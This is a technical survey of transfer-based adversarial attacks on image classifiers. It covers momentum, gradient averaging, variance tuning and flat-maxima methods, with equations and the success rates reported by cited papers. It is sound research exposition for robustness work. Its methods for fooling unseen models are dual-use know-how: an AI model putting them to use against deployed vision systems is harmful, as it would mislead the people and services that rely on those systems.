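# Flat maxima, gradient-norm penalties and the transfer of adversarial examples between models

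## Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and what makes a maximum flat

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, where the change, or perturbation, is a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. A person looking at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog, but the classifier returns a wrong label. Attackers compute the perturbation from the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to each pixel, so they need the model's weights. But the altered picture often fools other classifiers too, including ones whose weights the attackers have never seen. This property is called transferability. Attackers compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and try it on an unseen target model.

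*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) repeats the usual explanation for transfer, which is that different models learn similar decision boundaries around a given image. These boundaries still differ in detail, so a perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate may exploit a quirk that no other model shares. Since 2022 several attacks have tried to avoid such quirks by looking for a flat maximum, a point where the surrogate's loss is high and changes little nearby. Many papers call this a "flat minimum" because a flat maximum of the loss is a flat minimum of the negated loss. The idea comes from training neural networks, where researchers have long suspected that flat solutions work better on new data.

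### The basic attacks

Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, and let $J(x, y)$ be the surrogate's loss, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker wants a nearby image with a high loss:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} J(x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In this literature $\varepsilon$ is nearly always 16/255, so no value may change by more than 16 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

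The oldest gradient method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), spends the whole budget in one step. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This works well only if the loss is close to linear over that distance, and often it isn't. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\right)\right], \qquad x^{adv}_0 = x, \quad \alpha = \varepsilon / T .$$

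Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips the result back into the budget. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) includes the clipping in every update, while Dong and colleagues point out that one can instead set $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, since $T$ steps of that size cannot leave the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related method, starts from a random point near the image and leaves the step size free, so it needs clipping, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes.

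Each step requires one gradient evaluation, which is one forward and one backward pass of an image through the surrogate. FGSM therefore uses one per image, and I-FGSM with ten steps uses ten.

Dong and colleagues added momentum, a device from ordinary optimisation that keeps a running total of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient by that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right], \qquad g_0 = 0 .$$

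Dividing by the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) puts the gradients of different steps on one scale, because their raw sizes vary considerably. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. With $\mu = 0$, the method reduces to I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, $g$ is the plain sum of all normalised gradients so far, and transfer peaked at this value in Dong and colleagues' tests. Momentum requires no extra gradient evaluations.

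Their results with Inception v3, a convolutional network, as the surrogate show why researchers sought more than a higher loss. The figures are the percentages of perturbed images that each model misclassified.

| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
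| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Ten steps of I-FGSM succeed more often than a single step on the surrogate, but less often on every target. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on the targets gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's held up. They interpret the decline as overfitting. They suggest that each model has some exceptional regions of high loss around an image that other models lack, and that a greedy method like I-FGSM easily ends up in them. Momentum makes the search direction more stable, as successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions than under I-FGSM, and this may help move the image past such regions.

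They also suggest a more mundane explanation, that larger perturbations may transfer better. A pixel whose gradient sign flips from step to step ends close to where it began, whereas a steadier direction makes the perturbation larger in overall length, even though no single pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This could also explain the transfer of adversarial examples from any attack that smooths the gradient, including attacks said to find flatter maxima.

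### The usual test bed

Most later papers kept that experiment's settings of $\varepsilon = 16$, ten iterations and $\mu = 1$, along with its mix of ordinary and adversarially trained target networks. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. The three robust targets were trained with a variant called ensemble adversarial training, in which some of those examples come from other models.

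Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs that all seven of their models classified correctly from the validation set of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. Most later work uses a different 1,000 images, called the "ImageNet-compatible" set, from a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers gathered pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. They released these 1,000 for development and held back another 5,000 for the final scoring.

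Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a typical experimental setup in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. Each image has 299 by 299 pixels and three colour channels, so the attack can perturb 268,203 numbers. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255. Five of the models have ordinary training (two Inceptions, an Inception-ResNet and two ResNets), and three have ensemble adversarial training. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the target model misclassifies.

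The set has known faults. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating adversarial images with human judges, rejected it despite describing it as the one researchers predominantly use. Some of its pictures carry watermarks or look edited, and all have a standard size, unlike real photographs. *SCOOTER* also requires that the model under attack easily classify the clean images, because otherwise some successes would not reflect the strength of the attack. Such successes raise the rates of all attacks alike, so they inflate the absolute rates more than the gaps between methods. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Two attacks run on the same images share much of that error, but a one-point lead on one target is still weak evidence that one attack is better.

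### Where flatness came from

Interest in flat solutions began with the weights of networks rather than their inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed a training algorithm that searches for flat minima in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and gave a fuller account in *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays approximately constant. They prefer flat minima because the resulting networks take fewer bits to describe. Each weight needs only a few digits, whereas at a sharp minimum it needs many because a small rounding error ruins the fit. The minimum description length principle treats a network with a shorter description as simpler, and holds that simpler models generalise better, meaning they keep more of their accuracy on data they did not train on. The algorithm therefore looks for both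 low error and a large box around the weights inside which the network's outputs barely change.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to modern networks. Practitioners had noticed that networks generalise worse when each training step averages the gradient over a very large batch of examples. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with both small and large batches, and measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the final weights, relative to the loss itself. For a deep convolutional network on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, sharpness was about 9 with small batches and about 925 with large ones. Test accuracy was 89.2% with small batches and 87.3% with large ones, although training accuracy was practically equal. These results show only that sharpness correlates with poor generalisation,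 because batch size also changes other things. They also observed that the loss around sharp minima rises steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the dimensions in their example, and is fairly flat in most other directions.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made flatness something to optimise directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replace the training loss $L(w)$ by the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

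$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + v) .$$

The inner maximum equals the loss at $w$ plus the most that the loss can rise nearby, so it is low only if the loss is low at $w$ and rises little around it. Foret and colleagues motivate the objective with a theorem that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the loss on the whole data distribution is at most this worst nearby loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. In practice, they compute one gradient to find the approximate worst point and a second gradient there to update the weights. Each step therefore takes twice as much computation as usual, so they let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many epochs to keep the comparison fair. On CIFAR-10, the error of one wide residual network fell from 2.2% to 1.6%.

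Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, add the length of the gradient to the loss instead, and minimise $L(w) + \lambda \|\nabla L(w)\|_2$. Their reasoning starts from the mean value theorem. Between two neighbouring points the loss can differ by at most the distance between them times the largest gradient norm on the way, so small gradients mean a flat neighbourhood. The gradient of the penalty contains the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which is far too big to compute for a network. It appears only in a product with one vector, however, and a finite difference can estimate that product. With $v$ the gradient scaled to length one and $s$ a small step,

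$$\nabla^2 L(w)\, v \approx \frac{\nabla L(w + s v) - \nabla L(w)}{s} .$$

Substituting this gives an update that mixes two ordinary gradients, with $\delta = \lambda / s$:

$$(1 - \delta)\, \nabla L(w) + \delta\, \nabla L(w + s v) .$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ leaves only the second gradient, which is SAM. Zhao and colleagues treat SAM as the special case in which the penalty weight and step size are equal. They report that other mixtures of the two gradients do somewhat better, with 16.0% error on CIFAR-100 for one wide residual network, compared with 16.5% for SAM and 19.0% for standard training. These mixtures still double the computation, and *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) tries to avoid most of the increase by penalising only a few chosen layers.

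Not everyone accepts that flatness explains generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* argues that most definitions of flatness break down for deep networks with rectifier units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. In such a network, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the curvature of the loss but not the predictions. A network that generalises well therefore has equivalents with arbitrarily sharp minima. The objection is somewhat weaker for adversarial examples, because the perturbation budget fixes the scale of the pixels, but a milder version still applies to the classifier's outputs. Doubling all of its raw output scores changes the loss and its slopes but not the classifier's decisions, so comparing flatness values for an image across surrogates means little.

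### From weights to perturbations

At the end of their momentum paper, Dong and colleagues compared finding an adversarial example to training a model. In their analogy, the perturbation corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and unseen models to unseen data. Transferability then corresponds to generalisation, so techniques that improve one should improve the other. Their first example was momentum. Their second was using several surrogates at once, which corresponds to using more training data. Perturbations computed jointly on three networks fooled Inception v3, which was not among them, 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate of the three. Ge and colleagues later applied the same analogy to flatness.

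Transferring an adversarial example from a surrogate to target models is analogous to generalizing from training data to test data, but the SAM bound does not apply to it. The bound assumes that training and test data are independent draws from one distribution. A typical transfer attack uses a single surrogate, which amounts to a training set with one example, and the surrogate and targets are not drawn at random from a population of models. Whether flat adversarial examples transfer better therefore has to be tested by experiment.

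*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build better surrogates by sampling sets of weights near a trained network. Gubri and colleagues conjecture that the loss surfaces of the surrogate and target have much the same shape but are shifted relative to each other. If so, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss misses the corresponding peak of the target's, while an image on a broad peak still has a high loss on the target. They think this assumption is most reasonable for models of the same architecture or family.

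### Four criteria

The neighbourhood $B_r(x^{adv})$ is the set of images that differ from the current adversarial example $x^{adv}$ by at most $r$ in any pixel. The radius $r$ limits how far around $x^{adv}$ the attacker looks when judging flatness, whereas the budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far $x^{adv}$ can be from the original image. Attacks in this group maximise one of four quantities.

The lowest loss nearby is the counterpart of SAM, with the signs reversed:

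$$\min_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} J(x', y) .$$

The mean loss nearby replaces the worst point by an average over the neighbourhood, with every point equally likely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \left[ J(x', y) \right] .$$

The largest gradient norm nearby enters as a penalty on the loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker chooses:

$$J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \max_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 .$$

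And the mean gradient norm nearby does so with an average:

$$J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \left[ \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 \right] .$$

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies published attacks by the flatness criterion they use. In this classification, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) uses the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, two methods that average over random points use the mean loss, the gradient-penalty attacks PGN and GNP use the largest gradient norm, and the theoretically provable attack (TPA) uses the mean gradient norm. Criteria based on the loss measure zeroth-order flatness, and those based on its gradient measure first-order flatness. A criterion is worst-case if it takes a minimum or maximum over the neighbourhood, and average-case if it takes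 an expectation.

Their formal definitions differ slightly from what the attacks optimise. Qiu and colleagues define flatness of order $n$ as the largest or mean value of $\|\nabla^n J(x') - \nabla^n J(x)\|_2$ over the neighbourhood, which measures change relative to the centre. At order zero this fits the attacks well, since at the top of a peak the lowest loss nearby is the height of the peak minus the largest drop. At order one the definition can disagree with the gradient-norm penalty. A uniform slope has a constant gradient, so it is perfectly flat to first order by the definition, but if the slope is steep the penalty is large. The two agree at a true peak, where the gradient at the centre is zero. An adversarial image may not be at a peak, because the attack may have reached the limit of its budget while the loss was still rising.

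The argument that Zhao and colleagues use for weights also applies here, and it shows that the loss at a neighbouring point $x'$ cannot be lower than $J(x^{adv}, y)$ by more than the distance to $x'$ times the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood. A gradient penalty that reduces this norm therefore raises a lower bound on the nearby loss. The bound can be very loose, because it assumes that the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood applies all the way to $x'$.

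### Two peaks in one dimension

An invented example shows how the four criteria differ. Suppose that an image has only one number to perturb and that the surrogate's loss has two peaks, far enough apart to treat separately. At a distance $u$ from the top, the loss is $10 - 50u^2$ on the sharp peak and $9 - 2u^2$ on the flat one. An attacker who only maximizes the surrogate's loss would choose the sharp peak, since 10 is more than 9. Suppose also that the target's loss is the same curve shifted by 0.3. An image at the top of the surrogate's sharp peak then has a loss of $10 - 50 \times 0.09 = 5.5$ on the target, while an image at the top of the flat peak has a loss of $9 - 2 \times 0.09 = 8.82$.

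The flat peak transfers better only when the shift is larger than about 0.144, where the two peaks break even. At a shift of 0.1, the sharp peak would still give the target 9.5 and the flat one 8.98, so the plain attack would have picked the better peak.

The next table shows how the peaks compare at three neighbourhood radii. Each cell gives the sharp peak first and the flat peak second.

| Radius $r$ | Lowest loss | Mean loss | Largest slope | Mean slope |
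|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.50 / 8.98 | 9.83 / 8.99 | 10 / 0.4 | 5 / 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 8.00 / 8.92 | 9.33 / 8.97 | 20 / 0.8 | 10 / 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.50 / 8.82 | 8.50 / 8.94 | 30 / 1.2 | 15 / 0.6 |

The lowest loss within $r$ is $10 - 50r^2$ at the sharp peak and $9 - 2r^2$ at the flat one, so an attacker who maximises the lowest loss chooses the flat peak when $48r^2 > 1$, that is, when $r$ is above 0.144. This threshold equals the break-even shift because maximising the lowest loss within $r$ means preparing for the worst shift of up to $r$. The mean of $u^2$ over the interval from $-r$ to $r$ is $r^2/3$, so the mean loss drops only a third as far below the peak as the lowest loss does, and an attacker who maximises the mean chooses the flat peak only when $r$ is above 0.25. At a radius of 0.2, the first attacker chooses the flat peak and the second chooses the sharp one.

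The slope penalties have a second setting, the weight $\lambda$. The steepness of the sharp peak is $100u$ and that of the flat one is $4u$. At $r = 0.1$ the largest slopes are therefore 10 and 0.4, and the penalised scores are $10 - 10\lambda$ and $9 - 0.4\lambda$. The flat peak wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.104. The mean slopes are half as large, so a penalty on the mean needs twice the weight, about 0.208. Either penalty can choose the flat peak at a radius where neither loss criterion would, but it uses no extra information about the target. The attacker's choice of $\lambda$ only sets how much height to give up for flatness, and choosing the flat peak would be a mistake if the true shift were only 0.1.

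The slope is zero at the top of both peaks. A penalty on the gradient at the adversarial example alone would therefore be zero for both, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the sharp peak would still score higher, at 10 against 9. The difference between the peaks appears only at points some distance from the top, so all four criteria include points in a neighbourhood, and these attacks therefore need more gradient evaluations than MI-FGSM.

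Flatness alone is also useless to an attacker. Suppose that the surrogate's loss also has a perfectly flat plateau of height 1, where the classifier still labels the image correctly. The two loss criteria reject the plateau at every radius in the table, because its lowest and mean loss are both 1. A penalty on the largest slope rejects it only for moderate $\lambda$. At $r = 0.1$ the flat peak scores $9 - 0.4\lambda$, which falls below the plateau's score of 1 once $\lambda$ passes 20, and the attack would then settle on the plateau. Gubri and colleagues make the same point about surrogates, since the flattest possible loss surface has zero gradient everywhere and a gradient attack cannot move on it.

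For the one-dimensional peaks above, the worst drop in loss is always three times the mean drop, but in higher dimensions the ratio can be much larger. Suppose an image has $d$ pixel values and its loss curves only along the direction that changes all the pixels equally, with second derivative $-c$. The worst point of the neighbourhood changes every pixel by $r$ with the same sign and lowers the loss by $c\,d\,r^2/2$. A random point moves some pixels up and others down, so the changes nearly cancel, and the mean drop is only $c\,r^2/6$. The ratio is $3d$, or about 800,000 for the images in the standard test bed. Real loss surfaces curve in more than one direction, but Keskar and colleagues found that steepness with respect to the weights was confined to a small subspace. If the same holds for pixels, an attacker can sample a great many random neighbours of an image without finding the direction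 in which its loss falls steeply.

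## Averaging the loss over random nearby points

The most direct way to favour a flat maximum is to maximise the mean loss over a neighbourhood instead of the loss at a single image. An attacker cannot compute that mean exactly but can estimate it from $N$ random points. This is expected-loss sampling, and it needs only ordinary gradients. Write a nearby image as $x^{adv} + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise whose distribution does not depend on $x^{adv}$. Because differentiation is linear, the gradient of the mean loss is the mean of the gradients:

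$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_\xi \left[ J(x^{adv} + \xi, y) \right] = \mathbb{E}_\xi \left[ \nabla_x J(x^{adv} + \xi, y) \right] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv} + \xi_i, y) .$$

The estimate on the right is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Its typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 20 points the error is about 22% of the error with one random point, and halving it takes 80 points. Each point requires one gradient evaluation, so ten steps with 20 points require 200 evaluations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

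The attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the sign of an unbiased estimate can still be wrong. Suppose that at some pixel the mean gradient is a quarter of the gradient's standard deviation across random points, and that the errors are roughly normal. The sign is then wrong 40% of the time with one random point, 13% with 20 points and about 1% with 80. Errors are most likely where the mean gradient is small, and a wrong sign does the least harm there, so the first few points bring most of the benefit. Momentum also helps, because its running total combines gradients from the random points of all earlier steps.

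### What averaging rewards

A Taylor expansion shows which images have a high mean loss. Let $\xi$ change every pixel independently by a uniformly random amount between $-r$ and $r$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image. To second order,

$$J(x^{adv} + \xi, y) \approx J(x^{adv}, y) + \nabla J(x^{adv}, y)^\top \xi + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \xi^\top H \xi .$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise is as often negative as positive. In the last term, the product of the noise at two different pixels also averages to zero, while the square of the noise at one pixel averages to $r^2/3$. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

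$$\mathbb{E}_\xi \left[ J(x^{adv} + \xi, y) \right] \approx J(x^{adv}, y) + \frac{r^2}{6} \, \text{tr}(H) .$$

The trace, $\text{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the total curvature over any full set of perpendicular directions. At a maximum the loss curves downwards or not at all in every direction, so the trace is negative or zero. The mean loss therefore lies below the peak by an amount proportional to the total curvature, and maximising it penalises sharp curvature without computing any second derivative. The sharp peak in the one-dimensional example has a second derivative of $-100$. At a radius of 0.2 the formula gives $10 - 0.04 \times 100/6 = 9.33$, as in the table. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the factor $r^2/6$ becomes $\sigma^2/2$. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) explicitly includes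 the trace in its objective.

The formula also shows that averaging can miss steep changes in the loss. A uniform slope leaves the mean unchanged however steep it is, because increases on one side offset decreases on the other. Upward curvature raises the mean, so it can cancel the effect of downward curvature. At a saddle with a second derivative of $+100$ in one direction and $-100$ in another, the trace is zero, although the loss falls steeply in the second direction. Both cases matter because an adversarial image need not be at a maximum.

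The expansion holds only for radii over which the curvature stays roughly constant, and attacks use much larger ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on maximin flatness, uses $2\varepsilon$ for its own attack, $1.5\varepsilon$ for the variance-tuning attacks described below, and $3\varepsilon$ for PGN. Once $r$ reaches $\varepsilon$, the neighbourhood includes the original image, where the loss is usually low. At $2\varepsilon$ it includes every image within the budget. Even at $r = 1.5\varepsilon$, a random point's Euclidean distance from the centre is typically 87% of the length of the longest perturbation the budget allows. A single quadratic is unlikely to describe the loss over a region this large.

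The formula can fail even at tiny radii for common image classifiers. In networks built from rectifier units, the raw output scores are piecewise linear in the pixels. Within each linear piece the cross-entropy loss is convex, so the trace cannot be negative there. Any isolated peak must therefore lie on a crease where pieces meet, and second derivatives do not exist on a crease. Averaging still lowers such peaks. If the loss falls away from the top with slope $a$ on both sides, its mean over the interval from $-r$ to $r$ is $ar/2$ below the top, so averaging lowers steeper peaks more. The trace formula thus describes roughly how averaging affects a slightly smoothed version of the loss, and at large radii it gives little more than the direction of the effect.

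### The smoothed gradient

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, averaged gradients in this way several years before the attacks that aim for flat maxima. Their reason was noise. Earlier work on "shattered gradients" had found that a trained network's gradient can change erratically from one input to the next. Wu and colleagues suppose that accurate models agree on the broad shape of the loss around an image but differ in these small fluctuations, so a perturbation that follows the fluctuations of one model does not carry over to another. Their remedy is I-FGSM on a loss smoothed with Gaussian noise:

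$$G_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t + \xi_i, y), \quad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon \left[ x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(G_t) \right] .$$

For ImageNet they used $N = 20$ and $\sigma = 15$ with a budget of 15/255. Gaussian noise has no fixed radius, but uniform noise with the same standard deviation would have a radius of 26, or 1.7 times the budget.

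They compared five steps of this attack with 100 steps of I-FGSM, so both used 100 gradient evaluations per image. The test images were 5,000 photographs that all the models classified correctly. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Surrogate | Target | I-FGSM | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 62.2 | 82.2 |
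| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 24.1 | 49.2 |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

Overfitting during I-FGSM's hundred steps does not account for the gain. Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM's transfer declined as they added steps, but when Wu and colleagues ran it with only five steps on two of these pairs, it did worse than with a hundred, reaching 58.7% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and 15.9% in the other direction. The five-step experiment used its own random choice of images.

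Those two pairs also show that transfer is not symmetric. Wu and colleagues point out that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions. Averaging narrows the gap between the two directions only from 38 points to 33, so local noise in the VGG-13 gradient explains little of the gap.

Averaging and momentum each improve transfer, and using both improves it further. Five-step attacks crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded against DenseNet-121 65.6% of the time with momentum, 73.1% with averaging, and 86.5% with both. The attacks with averaging used twenty times as many gradient evaluations as the attack with momentum alone.

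Averaging may work because it leads the attack to a flatter maximum, or because it gives a better direction at each step. Wu and colleagues' results with FGSM, which takes a single step from the clean image and so cannot search among maxima, support the second explanation. On CIFAR-10, replacing the gradient in FGSM with an average over 100 points raised the success rate from 71.6% to 90.0% for perturbations computed on a small residual network and tested on a DenseNet. For two pairs of ImageNet models, they also measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The averaged gradient was more similar to the target's than the surrogate's raw gradient was, and the similarity rose steadily with the number of points.

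LeNet, an old, small network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, remained a poor surrogate even with averaging, which raised its multi-step success against the residual network only from 30.8% to 31.7%. Its loss presumably differs from that of better models in its broad shape as well as in its fluctuations. The noise must be large enough to smooth out the fluctuations but small enough that the averaged loss still resembles the original. In the one-step ImageNet tests, the best $\sigma$ was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

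Images from the averaged attack also stayed misclassified more often after rotation, blurring or JPEG compression, although the attack had used only Gaussian noise. This fits the idea that the perturbation depends less on fine details of the model or the image.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add neighbourhood averages to the momentum attack in a less direct way. At each step their VMI-FGSM computes how far the mean gradient around the current image differs from the gradient at the image itself, and it uses that difference to correct the gradient at the next step:

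$$v_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_{t-1} + \xi_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_{t-1}, y), \qquad v_0 = 0,$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) + v_t}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) + v_t\|_1} .$$

The image then moves by $\alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$, as in MI-FGSM. Wang and He call $v_t$ the gradient variance, though it is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance.

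Rearranging the numerator shows how the method differs from plain averaging:

$$\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) + v_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_{t-1} + \xi_i, y) + \left[ \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) - \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_{t-1}, y) \right] .$$

The first part is the averaged gradient from the previous step. The bracket is meant to update it by adding the change in the raw gradient since then. If the loss is smooth, the result is close to the average around the current image. If the raw gradient fluctuates as Wu and colleagues believe, the bracket brings back some of the noise that averaging removed, except where the fluctuations at the two images are similar enough to cancel. Stochastic variance reduced gradient, a training algorithm that Wang and He discuss as background, uses a correction of the same form, but the two gradients in its bracket come from the same training example,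 so much of their noise cancels.

Wang and He sample 20 uniformly random points within $1.5\varepsilon$ (24/255) of the image. Including the gradient at the image itself, this takes 21 gradient evaluations per step, or 210 over ten steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the surrogate every time, but VMI-FGSM's examples transferred more often. Its success rate was 71.7% on Inception v4, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM, 60.2% compared with 35.7% on ResNet-101, and 17.5% compared with 6.2% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2.

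The radius mattered more than the number of points. At a radius of zero, VMI-FGSM is the same as MI-FGSM, and a radius of only $0.2\varepsilon$ improved transfer considerably. Success on ordinary targets peaked at $1.5\varepsilon$, but success on adversarially trained targets was still rising at that radius, so the best radius depends on the target. Transfer improved greatly as the number of sampled points rose to 20, and only slowly after that.

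Variance tuning helps less when the attack already averages gradients over altered copies of the image. Several attacks do this, for example by random resizing, shifting or dimming. When Wang and He combined these three alterations with momentum, adding variance tuning raised success on Inception v4 from 85.4% to 88.6%, a gain of 3 points compared with 28 without the alterations. The gain remained large against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, where success rose from 45.2% to 64.7%. Noisy copies and altered copies therefore seem to have much the same effect on ordinary targets.

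### FEM and APP

Two attacks from 2023, the flatness-enhanced method (FEM) of Fang and colleagues and the adversarial pixel perturbation (APP) of Xu and colleagues, maximise the mean loss directly. In a momentum attack, this objective leads to the update

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\bar{G}_t}{\|\bar{G}_t\|_1}, \qquad \bar{G}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t + \xi_i, y) .$$

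The method samples all its random points around the current image and uses no correction from the previous step. Apart from the type of noise and the normalisation, it is Wu and colleagues' averaged gradient with momentum. The justification changed from removing noise to finding flat regions.

Qiu and colleagues reran both attacks alongside VMI-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They kept each attack's published settings but used 20 points per step, which they describe as double the usual number. One of the targets, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has a very different structure from ResNet-50. The figures are success rates in per cent.

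| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.5 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 20.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 72.8 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| APP | 83.1 | 79.6 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| FEM | 89.4 | 86.3 | 31.4 | 43.1 |

Both direct methods transferred better than variance tuning to all four targets, and a difference in the number of random points cannot explain this. Qiu and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they had no obvious motive to favour FEM over VMI-FGSM. One would expect this result if the correction in VMI-FGSM reintroduces noise, but the comparison does not isolate that correction, because the attacks may also differ in the neighbourhoods they sample.

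FEM and APP have the same objective, but their results differ by more than six points on the two Inception targets. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FEM reached 87.2% on Inception v4 and APP reached 79.2%. Details such as the radius and the sampling method can therefore matter nearly as much as the choice between direct averaging and variance tuning.

### Samples with similar losses

Qiu and colleagues maximise the mean of the sampled losses minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They argue that plain random sampling becomes less useful as an attack proceeds because, late in the optimisation, most sampled points have similar losses, so the standard deviation contributes almost nothing and the attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum.

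Such similarity is likely because images have so many pixels. Where the loss is close to linear, moving to a random point changes it by the dot product of the gradient $g$ and the noise $\xi$. This change has a standard deviation of $r\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$, whereas moving to the worst point in the neighbourhood lowers the loss by $r\|g\|_1$. If the gradient is equally large at every pixel, the worst-case drop is $\sqrt{3d}$ times the standard deviation, or about 900 times for an image in the standard test bed. In that case, if the loss could fall by 9 within the neighbourhood, it would typically differ by only 0.01 between random points. The ratio is smaller when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

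This is a stronger objection to the standard deviation term than to averaging itself. FEM and APP use the gradients at the sampled points, and points with equal losses can have very different gradients. For example, two points on opposite sides of a peak can have the same loss but opposite slopes, which together indicate that the top lies between them. Losses are also similar throughout the neighbourhood of a flat maximum, so similar losses may mean that the attack has already reached one.

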